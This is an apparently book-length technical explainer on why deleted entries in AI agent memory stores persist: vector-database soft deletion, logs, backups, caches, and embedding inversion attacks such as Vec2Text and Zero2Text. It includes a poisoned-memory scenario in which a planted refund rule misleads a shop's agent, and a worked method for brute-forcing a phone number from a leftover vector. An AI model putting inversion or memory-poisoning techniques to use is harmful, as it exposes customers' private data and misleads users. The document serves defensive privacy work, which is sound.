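Once the shop's staff find the refund rule and Dana Reyes's phone number in the memory store, they will probably delete both entries. Many vector databases use soft deletion, which marks an entry as deleted so that searches skip it but leaves its data on disk. A later job called index cleanup physically removes the marked entries. Database makers call it compaction, vacuuming or tombstone cleanup. (This compaction is unrelated to summarising an agent's history.) Depending on the database and its settings, the cleanup may run soon afterwards, after thousands more deletions, or never.

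### How an HNSW index finds an entry

Vector databases delay removal because of how their indexes work. The most widely used design is a graph in which each entry links to a few of its near neighbours. *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) introduced its best-known form, HNSW.

An HNSW graph has several layers. The bottom one, layer 0, contains every entry, and each higher layer contains a small random share of the entries in the layer below. For each new entry, the index draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and calculates the highest layer that the entry will join:

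$$l=\lfloor -\ln(u)\times m_L\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and $m_L$ is a setting. The chance that an entry reaches layer $k$ or higher is $e^{-k/m_L}$. If $m_L$ is 0.36, about 1 entry in 16 reaches layer 1 and about 1 in 256 reaches layer 2. Links in the sparse upper layers cover long distances, so a search can cross the graph in a few steps.

In each of the new entry's layers, the index links it to some of the nearest entries and links them back to it. Each entry can have only a limited number of links, so if a neighbour exceeds the limit, the index drops some of that neighbour's links. If the new link is among them, the new entry points to a neighbour that no longer points back.

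A search begins at a fixed entry point in the top layer. It compares the query with the entries linked to the current one, moves to the closest, and repeats this until no linked entry is closer. Then it goes down a layer and continues from the same entry. In layer 0 it keeps a list of the closest entries found so far, and it stops when every unexplored candidate is farther from the query than the farthest entry on the list.

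A graph of six entries is enough to show what goes wrong when an entry is removed. For simplicity, suppose each embedding is a single number.

| Entry | Content | Embedding | Links in layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opening hours | 0 | B, C |
| B | Delivery times | 2 | A, C |
| C | Planted refund rule | 4 | A, B, D |
| D | Exchange policy | 6 | C, E, F |
| E | Warranty terms | 7 | D, F |
| F | Repair service | 9 | D, E |

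A and C are also in layer 1, where they are linked, and every search starts at A. A customer asks about a broken zip, and the embedding of the question is 10. In layer 1, the search moves from A, at a distance of 10, to C, at a distance of 6. In layer 0, it moves to D, at a distance of 4, and then to F, at a distance of 1. Neither of F's links leads closer, so the search returns F, the entry about repairs.

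If the database removes C and all its links, the search starts at A, moves to B and stops, because B's only remaining link leads back to A. The agent asks about repairs and gets the delivery times. D, E and F are still in the database, but no path leads to them, so a longer list of candidates would not help.

If the database only marks C as deleted, C stays in the graph, and the search can still pass through it to reach F. When someone asks about a lost receipt and the question's embedding is 4, the search finds C, leaves it out of the results and returns B and D instead, so the agent no longer receives the refund rule.

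### Why removal is expensive

The database could remove C safely by adding a link from B to D, but in a large index the links that need repair are hard to find. *MERIT* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that each entry's record lists the links that lead out of it but not those that lead in. To find every entry that points to C, the database would have to scan the graph, run extra searches or store every link twice.

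Wu and colleagues timed three existing repair methods on a test set of ten million vectors, replacing 1% of the index in each of 50 rounds. Deleting an entry took between 2.2 and 14 times as long as inserting one. In a separate test, the share of true nearest neighbours that searches found with one of these methods fell from 99.6% to 98.8% after it had deleted half the entries.

The MERIT method finds a limited number of affected neighbours and reconnects them. It also gives each entry a version number so that searches ignore any outdated links the repair missed. A deletion then takes about as much work as an insertion. Slow deletion is therefore not inherent to graph indexes, but operators are still limited to the method their database uses today.

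*How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?* (Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui, 2025) compared three simpler options on HNSW. Marking entries as deleted was fastest, but search accuracy kept falling as updates accumulated, and the marked entries still took up memory. When entries were cut out without repairing the graph, accuracy fell at first, then levelled off. Rebuilding the whole graph from the remaining entries gave the best searches but was slow when deletions were small and frequent.

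One proposal for systems that need high accuracy is to mark deleted entries until accuracy is about to fall below a set limit, then rebuild the index. This makes sense for search quality, but how long a deleted phone number stays in the index then depends on search accuracy and not on how sensitive the entry is.

### From the delete call to physical removal

hnswlib, an open-source HNSW library, shows the basic steps. Its documentation for version 0.8.0 describes a function that marks an entry so that searches omit it, and another that removes the mark. The second function can work only because the vector and its links are still in place. The library has no cleanup job. It can let a new entry overwrite a marked one, but developers have to enable this when they create or load the index, and it is off by default. Version 0.9.0 has since come out, but Debian's *hnswlib* page shows that the stable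 release of Debian, a Linux distribution, still had 0.8.0 in June 2026.

The table compares hnswlib with four databases and libraries that agents commonly use. The pgvector extension stores embeddings in ordinary PostgreSQL table rows, so PostgreSQL's deletion rules apply to them.

| System | What a delete does at once | What removes the data from the index or table | How an operator can force removal | When searches stop returning the entry |
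|---|---|---|---|---|
| hnswlib 0.8.0 | Marks the entry | A new entry that overwrites it, if the developer has enabled this | Build a new index | At once, in the process that set the mark |
| Chroma on one machine (tested 2026) | Hides the entry | Nothing automatic | Rebuild the index with a maintenance tool | At once |
| Qdrant (November 2026) | Marks the entry | Any rebuild of the segment that holds it | Lower the cleanup thresholds or change the index settings | When Qdrant has applied the delete |
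| PostgreSQL with pgvector | Leaves a dead row in the table | The VACUUM command | Run VACUUM | When the delete commits |
| FAISS, HNSW index | Fails, because this index has no delete | Nothing | Build a new index | Never, unless the developer's code filters it out |

**Chroma.** On a single machine, Chroma keeps text in an SQLite database and vectors in HNSW index files built with hnswlib. In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues put 5,000 Wikipedia passages into Chroma and deleted 500. Chroma no longer returned the deleted passages, but the database directory had not shrunk, and the researchers extracted all 500 vectors from the index file almost unchanged.

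Deleted entries also accumulate. *HNSW index pruning*, a feature request by tazarov that was still open in July 2025, explains that Chroma uses hnswlib's default setting, so new entries never overwrite deleted ones. The request includes a script that adds and deletes 500 documents a hundred times. The resulting index is much larger than that of a similar collection that has only ever held 500 documents.

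An operator can force an index rebuild with Chroma Ops, a maintenance tool described on the Chroma Cookbook's *Maintenance* page. By default, the tool keeps a backup of the old index and prints the backup's location when it finishes. If the shop rebuilds the index to remove Dana Reyes's entry, staff also have to delete that backup. Chroma also has a built-in vacuum command, which its *Vacuum* page describes as a way to shrink the database. The page doesn't mention rebuilding the HNSW index, and it says most users don't need to run the command regularly.

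The Chroma Cookbook's *Concepts* page explains that the distributed version behind Chroma's cloud service instead writes each delete to a log first, and a background job later produces new versions of the index files. Searches run with strong consistency combine the files with the recent log, so they leave out deleted records even before that job runs. A garbage collector removes old versions once they pass a cutoff, but always keeps a minimum number. If a collection receives no more writes, its old versions could therefore remain well past the cutoff.

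**Qdrant** divides a collection into segments and marks deleted entries within them. According to Qdrant's *Optimizer* page, a cleanup job rebuilds a segment without its marked entries when the segment holds at least 1,000 entries and more than 20% of them are marked. If the shop's agent had 10,000 memories in one segment, deleting the refund rule and the phone number would mark 0.02% of them. The job would not start until staff had deleted more than 2,000.

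Marked entries can disappear sooner, because Qdrant drops them whenever it rebuilds a segment, such as when it merges small segments or indexes one that has grown. An operator can lower both thresholds for a single collection. A threshold of 0.01% would be low enough for the shop's two entries to trigger a rebuild. Changing the collection's HNSW settings also makes Qdrant rebuild any segments that don't match the new settings, which can take a long time in a large collection. Since version 1.17.0, Qdrant can list completed rebuilds, so the operator can check that one has happened.

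A delete in Qdrant does not always take effect at once. With the Python, TypeScript, .NET and Java clients, a delete request normally returns only when the change is visible to searches, but with the Go and Rust clients and the REST interface, it can return earlier. An optional mode, added in version 1.17.1, hides large amounts of new data until Qdrant has indexed them. In this mode, a single write that waits for confirmation can delay all later updates, including deletes, until the indexing finishes. If the shop restarted its agent during such a delay, the agent could still retrieve the refund rule.

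**PostgreSQL and pgvector.** According to PostgreSQL's documentation, deleted rows remain in their table until VACUUM runs. PostgreSQL normally runs VACUUM automatically once enough rows have changed, and an operator can also run it by hand. Two deleted rows in a large table may remain for a long time before the automatic run.

**FAISS, Weaviate and Pinecone.** When Chakraborttii and colleagues tried to delete entries from FAISS's HNSW index, the library returned an error. A developer who uses that index has to keep a list of deleted entries and filter them out of search results, or build a new index without them. After the researchers deleted a tenth of the records from Weaviate 1.26.6, its data grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes. This suggests that Weaviate marked the records as deleted without removing them. The researchers could not confirm this because they could not read its file format,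 and a later cleanup might still have removed the vectors. They also name Pinecone, a hosted database, as a system that marks deleted entries, but they did not test it.

Most of these cleanup mechanisms depend on further activity. A new entry has to overwrite an old one, a segment has to grow or merge, or enough other entries have to change. The agent probably generated most of that activity, so once the shop shuts the agent down, a deleted entry may stay on disk longer than it would have in a busy database. An operator who wants the data gone after a shutdown should force the cleanup.

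### Copies outside the index

Even a full rebuild of the index leaves other copies of an entry. The most readable is the text itself, which single-node Chroma stores in SQLite. When SQLite deletes a row, it normally marks the space as free without overwriting the bytes. Chakraborttii and colleagues point out that someone could recover a deleted encryption key from this free space, and the same is true of a phone number. Developers can turn on SQLite's secure_delete setting to overwrite deleted content with zeros. PostgreSQL's VACUUM likewise makes space available for new rows, but the old bytes may remain until a new row overwrites them.

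Many databases also keep a write-ahead log, a record of each change that lets them recover after a crash. If the log still covers the day the agent saved Dana Reyes's number, it contains the number. Chroma's log can amount to a complete second copy. In one example in the Chroma Cookbook, a database with 10,000 records also has 10,000 log entries. The Cookbook's *Rebuilding Chroma DB* page describes how to delete a damaged index and have Chroma rebuild it from the log, if nobody has cleaned the log.

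Recent versions of Chroma prune the log automatically. If a database was created on a version older than 0.5.6, pruning starts only after the vacuum command has been run once. An operator can also turn pruning off to make recovery easier. Because Chroma stores the log in SQLite, pruned entries may also leave readable bytes in free pages.

Deleting a whole collection can also leave files on disk. The Chroma Cookbook warns that a file-system error, most often on Windows, can prevent Chroma from removing the collection's index directory, which then no longer belongs to any collection. Chroma Ops can find and delete such directories.

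Replicas receive a delete after the main database does, so a search that reaches a replica in the meantime can still return the deleted entry. A replica may also run cleanup on its own schedule, so forcing a cleanup on the main server doesn't necessarily clean the replica's files.

Later cleanup doesn't change existing snapshots and backups. Chakraborttii and colleagues note that a deleted vector can stay in a backup for months, and that rebuilding an index doesn't affect copies made earlier. Deleting the backup can also be a soft deletion, because cloud storage services often offer versioning to protect files against accidental loss. Alibaba Cloud's *Delete marker* page explains that deleting a file from versioned storage only adds a marker, and that removing the marker makes the file accessible again. To get rid of the backup, the shop would have to delete that version of the file.

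### How a deleted rule can return

The filter keeps the refund rule from reaching a restarted agent, but a marked entry can still affect which other entries a search finds. Chakraborttii and colleagues built a FAISS index of 1,000 vectors and compared searches that passed through 50 vectors marked as deleted with searches of an index that didn't contain them. The results differed in 95% of cases. All the test queries lay very close to the deleted vectors, where the difference should be greatest, so the effect on ordinary queries is probably smaller. At worst, the shop's agent would get a slightly different selection of genuine policies.

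The greater danger is that the rule becomes searchable again. Restoring a backup made before the deletion brings the rule back without its deletion mark, perhaps months later, when the people who dealt with the incident have left. Staff could repeat the deletions after a restore if they kept a list of deleted entries outside the database. If the list were inside the database, the restore would replace it with an old version.

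A database can also lose the mark without anyone restoring a backup. A program that uses hnswlib directly holds the index in memory and has to save it to a file. If the program crashes after marking the rule but before saving, the next process loads the old file and can retrieve the rule. The same problem arises if two processes load separate copies of the index, because a mark in one copy doesn't appear in the other. Chroma reduces this risk by recording changes in its log first. It then uses the log to apply any changes missing from the index file, according to the Chroma Cookbook's *Write-ahead Log (WAL)* page.

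The rule can also return from its original source. The ticket with the false notice may still be in the shop's helpdesk system. If a nightly job embeds all tickets so that the agent can search them, the next run may create a new entry with the same text. The earlier deletion doesn't affect this entry, because it has its own identifier and no deletion mark. Staff have to remove the ticket or exclude it from the job before the job runs again.

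### What a deleted phone number still exposes

The filter does not protect Dana Reyes's number from people who read the files directly, such as an administrator, an employee of the hosting company, or an intruder who finds a badly configured backup. They don't query the database, so its query log would show nothing unusual.

What they find depends on how far the cleanup has gone. The number may still be in ordinary digits in free pages, the log or an old snapshot. If only the vector remains, they can sometimes reconstruct the text from it. Rebuilding the index and rewriting the database file remove the copies there, but not those in backups. Encrypting each entry with its own key and later destroying the key can make every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups, but the shop would have to set this up before the agent saves anything.

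If Dana Reyes asks the shop to erase her number, staff can't confirm that it is gone by searching for it, because a search tests only the filter. To give her a reliable answer, they would have to confirm that the cleanup has run and know how long the shop keeps its logs and backups.

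## What can be read from leftover embeddings

Suppose the shop's staff have deleted Dana Reyes's entry and overwritten its text, but the index file still holds its vector. An intruder who copies that file gets several hundred numbers and no readable words. The intruder may be able to reconstruct some or all of the text from those numbers, a process called embedding inversion. It works best on short texts and usually requires access to the encoder, the model that computed the embedding.

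### How Vec2Text corrects its guesses

Nobody can simply run an encoder backwards, but anyone who can use it can test a guess. They embed the guess and measure how close the result lies to the stolen vector. If $\phi$ is the encoder and $e$ is the stolen vector, the attacker is looking for the text

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x),e)$$

whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction as $e$. There are far too many possible texts to try them all. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced a shortcut called Vec2Text, which uses two language models:

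1. The first model has learned from millions of texts and their embeddings. It turns the stolen vector into a first guess.
2. The encoder embeds the guess.
3. The second model receives the stolen vector, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two, and the guess itself. It then writes a corrected text.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to 50 rounds.

In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about the German painter Nabo Gass.

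| Guess | Birth date | Birthplace | Similarity to the stolen vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | 0.99 |
| 4 | The same, with a missing comma restored | Ebingen | 1.00 |

The second guess had the wrong day and town, yet its similarity to the original already rounded to 0.99. The fourth matched the original exactly. Recovering an exact date or place can therefore depend on very small differences between vectors.

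Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), embedded with an open encoder called GTR-base. Its first guess was never exactly right, but it recovered 92% of passages exactly when it kept several candidate texts in each round of correction. Most of the improvement came from giving the correction model the encoder's embedding of its current guess. With one candidate per round, 50 rounds of correction recovered 52.0% of passages exactly with that embedding and 4.2% without it.

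Longer texts were much harder to recover. On an older OpenAI encoder, Vec2Text recovered 60.9% of passages of about 32 tokens but only 8.0% of passages averaging 81 tokens. An inexact reconstruction can still expose someone. From hospital notes cut to 32 tokens, Morris and colleagues recovered 89% of patients' full names (fictitious names inserted for research), although they recovered only 26% of the notes word for word.

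*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main experiments with the published models and got similar results, including the weakness on longer texts. It also recovered some passwords in a leaked list from their embeddings, even though passwords often have little meaning for an encoder to capture. An agent's stored credentials therefore aren't safe just because they look like random characters.

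### Inversion with newer encoders and less access

Vec2Text needs a separate pair of models for each encoder. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained new pairs for two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. Training the OpenAI pair took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. They tested the models on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a short agent memory, with at most five rounds of correction. Apart from capitalization, the reconstructions matched the original text for 47.4% of health-related prompts on the OpenAI encoder and 31.6% on Mistral's. For general prompts, the rates were 24.5% and 18.5%.

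The health prompts may have been easier to reconstruct because they repeat phrasing, such as questions about the symptoms of a disease. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers correctly, but their results show that a well-equipped attacker can often reconstruct short texts from a current commercial encoder's vectors.

Other methods need less preparation. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, describe an attack with no training phase and no leaked pairs of texts and vectors. A ready-made language model proposes many possible next words for a sentence, and the attacker's own encoder embeds the results. The attacker sends some of these candidates to the target encoder and uses its answers to fit a matrix $W$ that translates between the two encoders:

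$$\min_W \sum_i \lVert e_iW-\tilde e_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

Here $e_i$ is the attacker's embedding of candidate $i$, $\tilde e_i$ is the target encoder's embedding of the same text, and $\lambda$ limits the size of the entries of $W$. The attacker uses $W$ to estimate how well the remaining candidates match the stolen vector without sending them to the target encoder. The attack keeps the best candidates, adds another word and fits $W$ again. It sends about 2,180 texts to the target encoder for each reconstruction.

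Kim and colleagues measured the results with ROUGE-L, which rewards words that come back in the right order. It uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that sequence has $L$ words, the reconstruction has $m$ and the original has $n$, the usual form of the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Suppose Dana Reyes's entry reads "Dana Reyes asked for a call back on 555-0142", and an attacker reconstructs "Diana Reyes asked for a call on 555-0199". If the phone number counts as one word, the texts have nine and eight words, and six match in order. The score is (2 × 6)/17, or about 0.71, even though the first name and the number are wrong. A reconstruction with a much lower score could still contain the right surname.

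On web passages embedded with text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text scored about 0.26, compared with 0.08 for Vec2Text. But Kim and colleagues had trained Vec2Text on only 1,000 texts, and it normally needs millions. The comparison therefore applies to attackers with little data and doesn't show that Zero2Text beats a fully trained inverter. Zero2Text's reconstructions tend to convey the subject and some names. From a passage about a communication standard for building automation, it recovered the name BACnet and described the standard's purpose in different words.

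An attacker can also avoid querying the encoder during the attack. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes an inverter that needs no access to the encoder once the inverter is trained. Its reported accuracy on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, an open encoder, is 81.3%. An attacker could run such an inverter offline on a stolen database, and the encoder's provider would see no suspicious queries.

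All the attacks that *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares need either access to the target's encoder or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. An intruder who steals a database without knowing its encoder may have neither. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec for this situation. It learns to translate vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one by matching the overall arrangement of the two collections. The attacker can then invert the translated vectors with an existing tool.

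For some pairs of encoders, an attack using vec2vec revealed information from up to 80% of 50 company emails, as judged by a language model. The reconstructions were rough, but some included people's names or showed that an email concerned an expense report. The attack also needs many vectors from the unknown encoder. In a test on one pair of encoders, the translated vector was closest to the correct target in 81% of cases when Jha and colleagues had 50,000 such vectors, but in only 1% when they had 10,000. A small shop's memory store may therefore hold too few vectors for the attack, while a large company's could hold enough.

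### Reconstructing deleted entries

Chakraborttii and colleagues tried to recover text from the 500 deleted vectors they had extracted from Chroma's index file, and from 500 vectors in a FAISS index. They used GTR-base as the encoder and the published Vec2Text models without further training. They also ran experiments on biographies, medical records and images.

| Deleted data | Records tested | What the researchers recovered |
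|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles in Chroma | 500 | ROUGE-L of 0.207 |
| Biographies of living people | 98 | 25.5% of names, 46.4% of places, 6.2% of organisations |
| Synthetic clinical records | 1,000 | 65.0% of first names, 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses |
| Synthetic patient histories | 1,000 | All age and gender markers |
| Real intensive-care notes | 100 | ROUGE-L of 0.005 before fine-tuning |
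| Photographs of faces | 158 | Correct identity for 99% |

Only the Chroma vectors clearly survived a successful deletion. The FAISS index rejected the deletion, and the researchers recovered no vectors from Weaviate.

The study's comparison condition, labeled hard deletion, consisted of encrypting the vectors and throwing away the key. Its recovery rate of 0% shows that Vec2Text cannot read encrypted vectors, but doesn't measure how well a database's own index cleanup works.

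Some of the 0.207 score comes from common words that fluent English shares with almost any passage, so it does not mean that the attack recovered a fifth of the text. Vec2Text still scored about 0.073 when Chakraborttii and colleagues added so much noise that nothing useful remained in the vectors. The score attributable to the vectors is therefore closer to 0.13, which is enough to convey the subject of many passages but far from a full copy.

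The length of the records probably lowered the score. The GTR-base models were trained on passages of at most 32 tokens, while the Wikipedia records ran to 512 characters, usually 100 tokens or more. A single round of correction reached 98.4% of the final score, so the repeated corrections that made Vec2Text so accurate on short passages added almost nothing here. Agent memories are often only a sentence long, so an attacker might recover them more accurately. The single round took about 31 milliseconds per record, so one GPU could process a million records in under nine hours.

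**Names and places.** Language models can produce plausible names by chance, so the researchers ran Vec2Text on 200 random vectors. Although 42% of the outputs contained a person's name, none had a surname that matched the clinical records. The 49.9% therefore reflects information in the vectors. Their 73.4% recovery rate for gender is less impressive, since guessing between two values would be right about half the time. A stricter test used 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the live data. Vec2Text recovered names or places from nine of them.

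**Clinical notes.** The synthetic records were more regular than real medical writing. On real intensive-care notes, Vec2Text recovered almost nothing until the researchers fine-tuned it on 43,324 pairs from medical transcripts, plus repeated examples from the intensive-care collection. With a wider search for candidate texts, ROUGE-L then reached 0.232 on the notes they retained. An attacker would therefore need medical text similar to the target's.

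Chakraborttii and colleagues blame the poor initial result on unfamiliar clinical language. Length may have mattered too, because Morris and colleagues cut notes from the same collection to 32 tokens each and recovered most of the names using models trained on Wikipedia.

The researchers compared each deleted face vector with labelled vectors still in the database and assigned it the identity of the closest matches. This identified the right person in 99% of the 158 deleted images, which came from a set of 4,324 photographs of 158 people. They did not reconstruct any photographs. An intruder would need other labelled pictures of the same person, which many face databases contain. A similar test assigned all 50 deleted images of tissue samples to the correct one of two classes.

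Many databases save space by quantisation, which stores vectors less precisely. Storing each number in eight bits kept 93% of Vec2Text's original ROUGE-L score, replacing groups of numbers with short codes kept 78%, and reducing each number to one bit kept 59%. Subtracting the 0.073 that Vec2Text scores on useless vectors lowers these figures to about 90%, 66% and 37%.

Seputis and colleagues, by contrast, found that eight-bit quantisation protected well against Vec2Text. The findings may differ because rounding destroys the fine detail needed to reconstruct a text exactly but preserves enough information to recover its subject. If so, quantisation would protect a date or a password better than it protects the fact that a customer asked about an illness.

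**Other encoders.** Chakraborttii and colleagues claim that an attacker doesn't need to know the victim's encoder, but their experiments don't support this. They took 50 texts reconstructed from GTR-base vectors and used three other encoders to measure their similarity to the originals, which was between 0.86 and 0.90. This shows that different encoders capture similar meaning from the same English text, but the researchers never inverted vectors from those three encoders.

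The GTR-base models achieved a ROUGE-L of only 0.020 on OpenAI vectors. The score was low because the inverter did not match the encoder, and Elaasar and Lopes's results with matching models show that OpenAI vectors are not inherently safe. Jha and colleagues' vec2vec is a better test of an attack on an unknown encoder.

Leftover vectors can also slow searches, because searches still pass through them. In a FAISS index of 1,000 vectors, a query took 34.8 microseconds with 50 deleted vectors in the graph and 33.3 microseconds without them, a difference of 4.3%. The researchers suggest that someone with ordinary query access could use this difference to tell whether a database had removed an entry or only hidden it.

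In practice, this would be difficult. The difference was 1.5 microseconds on a local index, and delays over a network usually vary by much more. The attacker would also need timings from before the deletion. Even a successful measurement would show only that a leftover entry exists and reveal none of its content.

### Why noise and rotation don't protect deleted vectors

A database can add random noise to its vectors to make inversion harder. When Morris and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number, search quality fell by about 2%. The recovered text's BLEU score, which measures how well its short runs of words match the original, fell to 13% of its previous level. However, they had trained their inverter only on vectors without noise, and they warn that one trained with noise might do better.

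Chakraborttii and colleagues tested much stronger noise. With a standard deviation of 0.048, ROUGE-L fell to 0.083, close to the score for useless vectors, but searches found only 55.8% of the correct top ten results. They conclude that noise strong enough to protect a deleted entry ruins searches for live ones. Because they didn't test noise as weak as 0.01, their results don't contradict the earlier finding.

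Zero2Text provides better evidence against relying on weak noise. On medical abstracts, a moderate noise setting reduced its ROUGE-L only from about 0.26 to 0.23. The strongest setting reduced it to about 0.14, compared with 0.10 for a random-noise baseline. An operator who tests a defense only against Vec2Text could therefore overestimate how well it protects the embeddings.

Noise protects a vector only if it is added before an intruder copies the vector, while the agent still needs the entry for searches. Once the entry is no longer needed, an operator who can add heavier noise could just as easily overwrite the vector with zeros.

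Another approach multiplies every vector by a secret matrix $T$ that rotates them all in the same way. Rotation leaves the similarity between any two vectors unchanged, because $T^{\top}T$ is the identity matrix:

$$(Tu)\cdot(Tv)=u^{\top}T^{\top}Tv=u\cdot v$$

Rotating the stored vectors doesn't change search results, as long as the database rotates each query too. When Chakraborttii and colleagues ran Vec2Text on 500 rotated vectors, it scored only 0.073. After they reversed the rotation, the score rose to 0.215, about the same as for vectors that had never been rotated.

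Rotation protects against someone who steals only the index file. But the system has to keep $T$ while it serves live queries, and an intruder who also copies the server's configuration may find it there. Deleting Dana Reyes's entry doesn't destroy the matrix, because every other customer's entry depends on it. An intruder with enough vectors might not even need $T$. Rotation preserves how the vectors are arranged relative to one another, and vec2vec uses that arrangement, although Jha and colleagues did not test it on rotated vectors.

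Secretly changing the length of each vector is an even weaker protection. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by scaling every vector back to length 1. Encryption, by contrast, lets an operator give entries separate keys and destroy a deleted entry's key, as Chakraborttii and colleagues propose.

### What this means for an agent's memory

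An agent's memory store often keeps the original text beside its vector, so an intruder may be able to read someone's phone number directly, without reconstructing it from the vector. Operators worried about leftover vectors should therefore deal with leftover text first.

Inversion matters when only the vectors survive. This can happen if staff overwrite deleted text and clean the logs but don't rebuild the index. Some companies also send only embeddings to a hosted vector database and keep the text on their own servers. If such a company later deletes the text, the hosting service may still hold vectors from which someone could reconstruct part of it.

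Numbers may be harder to recover than names. In the synthetic clinical records, Vec2Text recovered half the surnames but no birth dates or medical record numbers. However, an attacker who knows the rest of a sentence can embed it with each possible number and compare the results with the leftover embedding. If they know the exact wording of Dana Reyes's entry and the first three digits of her phone number, only 10,000 endings remain. The sentence with the right ending should have a similarity of almost exactly 1. At the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues quote for OpenAI's encoder, embedding 10,000 sentences of 15 tokens would cost about 1.5 cents. None of these studies tested this on phone numbers, and noise or quantisation could make the match less certain.

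The shop's staff can use the same comparison to check their cleanup. Before they discard the text of Dana Reyes's entry, they can embed it and compare the result with every vector in the index file, including those marked as deleted. A near-perfect match would mean her vector is probably still there.

The refund rule's leftover vector is much less dangerous. The shop's agent reads retrieved text, so a vector without its text gives a new session no instruction to follow.

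## Caches that outlive the agent

By Wednesday, the shop's staff have deleted the refund rule and Dana Reyes's number from the memory store and forced the database to clean up. Then a customer asks about a lost receipt and hears that refunds under 300 euros need no proof of purchase. A cache saved that answer when the agent gave it to someone else on Monday. Caches keep the results of earlier work so that a system doesn't have to repeat it. Most run outside the agent's process, so neither killing the agent nor cleaning its memory empties them.

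### Four kinds of cache

The caches around an agent differ in how closely a new request has to match an old one, and in what they return.

| Cache | What has to match | What the cache returns | Usual location | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic cache | A question with a similar embedding | The earlier answer | A database | The operator's choice, sometimes unlimited |
| Exact-match response cache | The same web address or text | The earlier response | A gateway or database | The operator's choice |
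| Embedding cache | A hash of the same text | The text's embedding | A database or local files | The developer's choice, sometimes unlimited |
| Prompt or attention cache | The same opening text in the prompt | The keys and values the model computed from it | The model server's memory or disk | Minutes to 24 hours at large providers |

The first three normally survive a restart of the agent, but they survive a restart of their own server only if they write to disk. Redis, a database that often serves as a cache, keeps its data in RAM but can also save it to disk. GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, can keep answers in SQLite and vectors in FAISS. The SQLite file survives a restart, but the FAISS index survives only if the program has saved it.

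Expiry settings vary just as much. RedisVL, a Python library for Redis, gives semantic cache entries no expiry by default, according to Redis. A wrong answer cached this way could last for years. In Microsoft's set-up example for Azure API Management, a gateway between applications and AI models, answers expire after 60 seconds.

Operators can empty most of these caches by hand. Redis's *Use the LangCache API and SDK* shows how to delete one entry, all entries with a given attribute, or every entry in the company's hosted semantic cache. To delete only Dana Reyes's answers, the shop would need a customer attribute, which it has to define when it creates the cache because Redis doesn't allow attribute changes afterward. A delete-by-attribute request that names no attribute erases every answer, and Redis warns that this is irreversible.

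Exact-match caches are stricter about what they return. Microsoft's *Custom caching in Azure API Management* describes one whose key is the web address, plus any request headers an operator adds. Microsoft says that, by default, this cache skips requests with credentials in an Authorization header.

Prompt caches belong to the model provider, which sets their lifetimes.

| Service | Default lifetime | Longer option |
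|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 5 minutes | At least 1 hour |
| Amazon Bedrock | 5 minutes on many models, at least 30 on GPT-5.6 | 1 hour on many Claude models |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | At least 30 minutes | At least 12 hours |
| Azure OpenAI, GPT-5.4 and older | 5 to 10 minutes without use, at most 1 hour after the last use | Up to 24 hours on some models |
| Azure OpenAI, models newer than GPT-5.4 | Up to 24 hours | None |

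Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says the company holds this data only in memory. OpenAI may store it in encrypted form on storage attached to its GPU machines for up to 24 hours, and Microsoft also moves it to such storage under its 24-hour setting. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets customers clear the cache manually, and Azure customers can't opt out of caching. AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* says each hit resets the expiry timer, so an entry in steady use can last much longer than five minutes.

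A provider's prompt cache cannot bring back the deleted refund rule, because it matches only identical opening text and a new prompt no longer contains the rule. However, data computed from Dana Reyes's number may remain on the provider's machines for some hours. OpenAI also describes how someone could probe the cache by submitting a guessed prompt and checking for a cache hit, which would show that the same text had been processed before. Giving each customer a separate cache key helps prevent this.

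Companies that run their own models can keep attention caches for much longer. *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shah, 2026) lists systems that compute keys and values for whole documents in advance or spread them over several tiers of storage. According to *Contiguity, Not Importance* (2026), two such designs, RAGCache and TurboRAG, don't address how to update the saved data when a document changes. If the shop edits its refund policy but keeps the cache made from the old version, the model may still use the old policy.

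### What happens in a semantic cache hit

A semantic cache handles each question in four steps:

1. An encoder computes the question's embedding.
2. The cache finds the stored question with the closest embedding.
3. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the cache returns the stored answer.
4. Otherwise, the model answers, and the cache stores the new question, its embedding and the answer.

If $q$ is the new question, $k$ the stored one, $E$ the encoder and $\tau$ the threshold, a hit requires

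$$\cos(E(k),E(q))\ge\tau$$

Monday's question, "I lost my receipt, can I still get my money back?", had the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). Suppose Wednesday's customer asks "Can I get a refund without a receipt?", with the embedding (0.96, 0.28, 0). The similarity is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28, or about 0.94. RedisVL's default threshold is a cosine distance of 0.1, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.9, so the cache returns Monday's answer. Because the agent never searches its memory, the deletion makes no difference.

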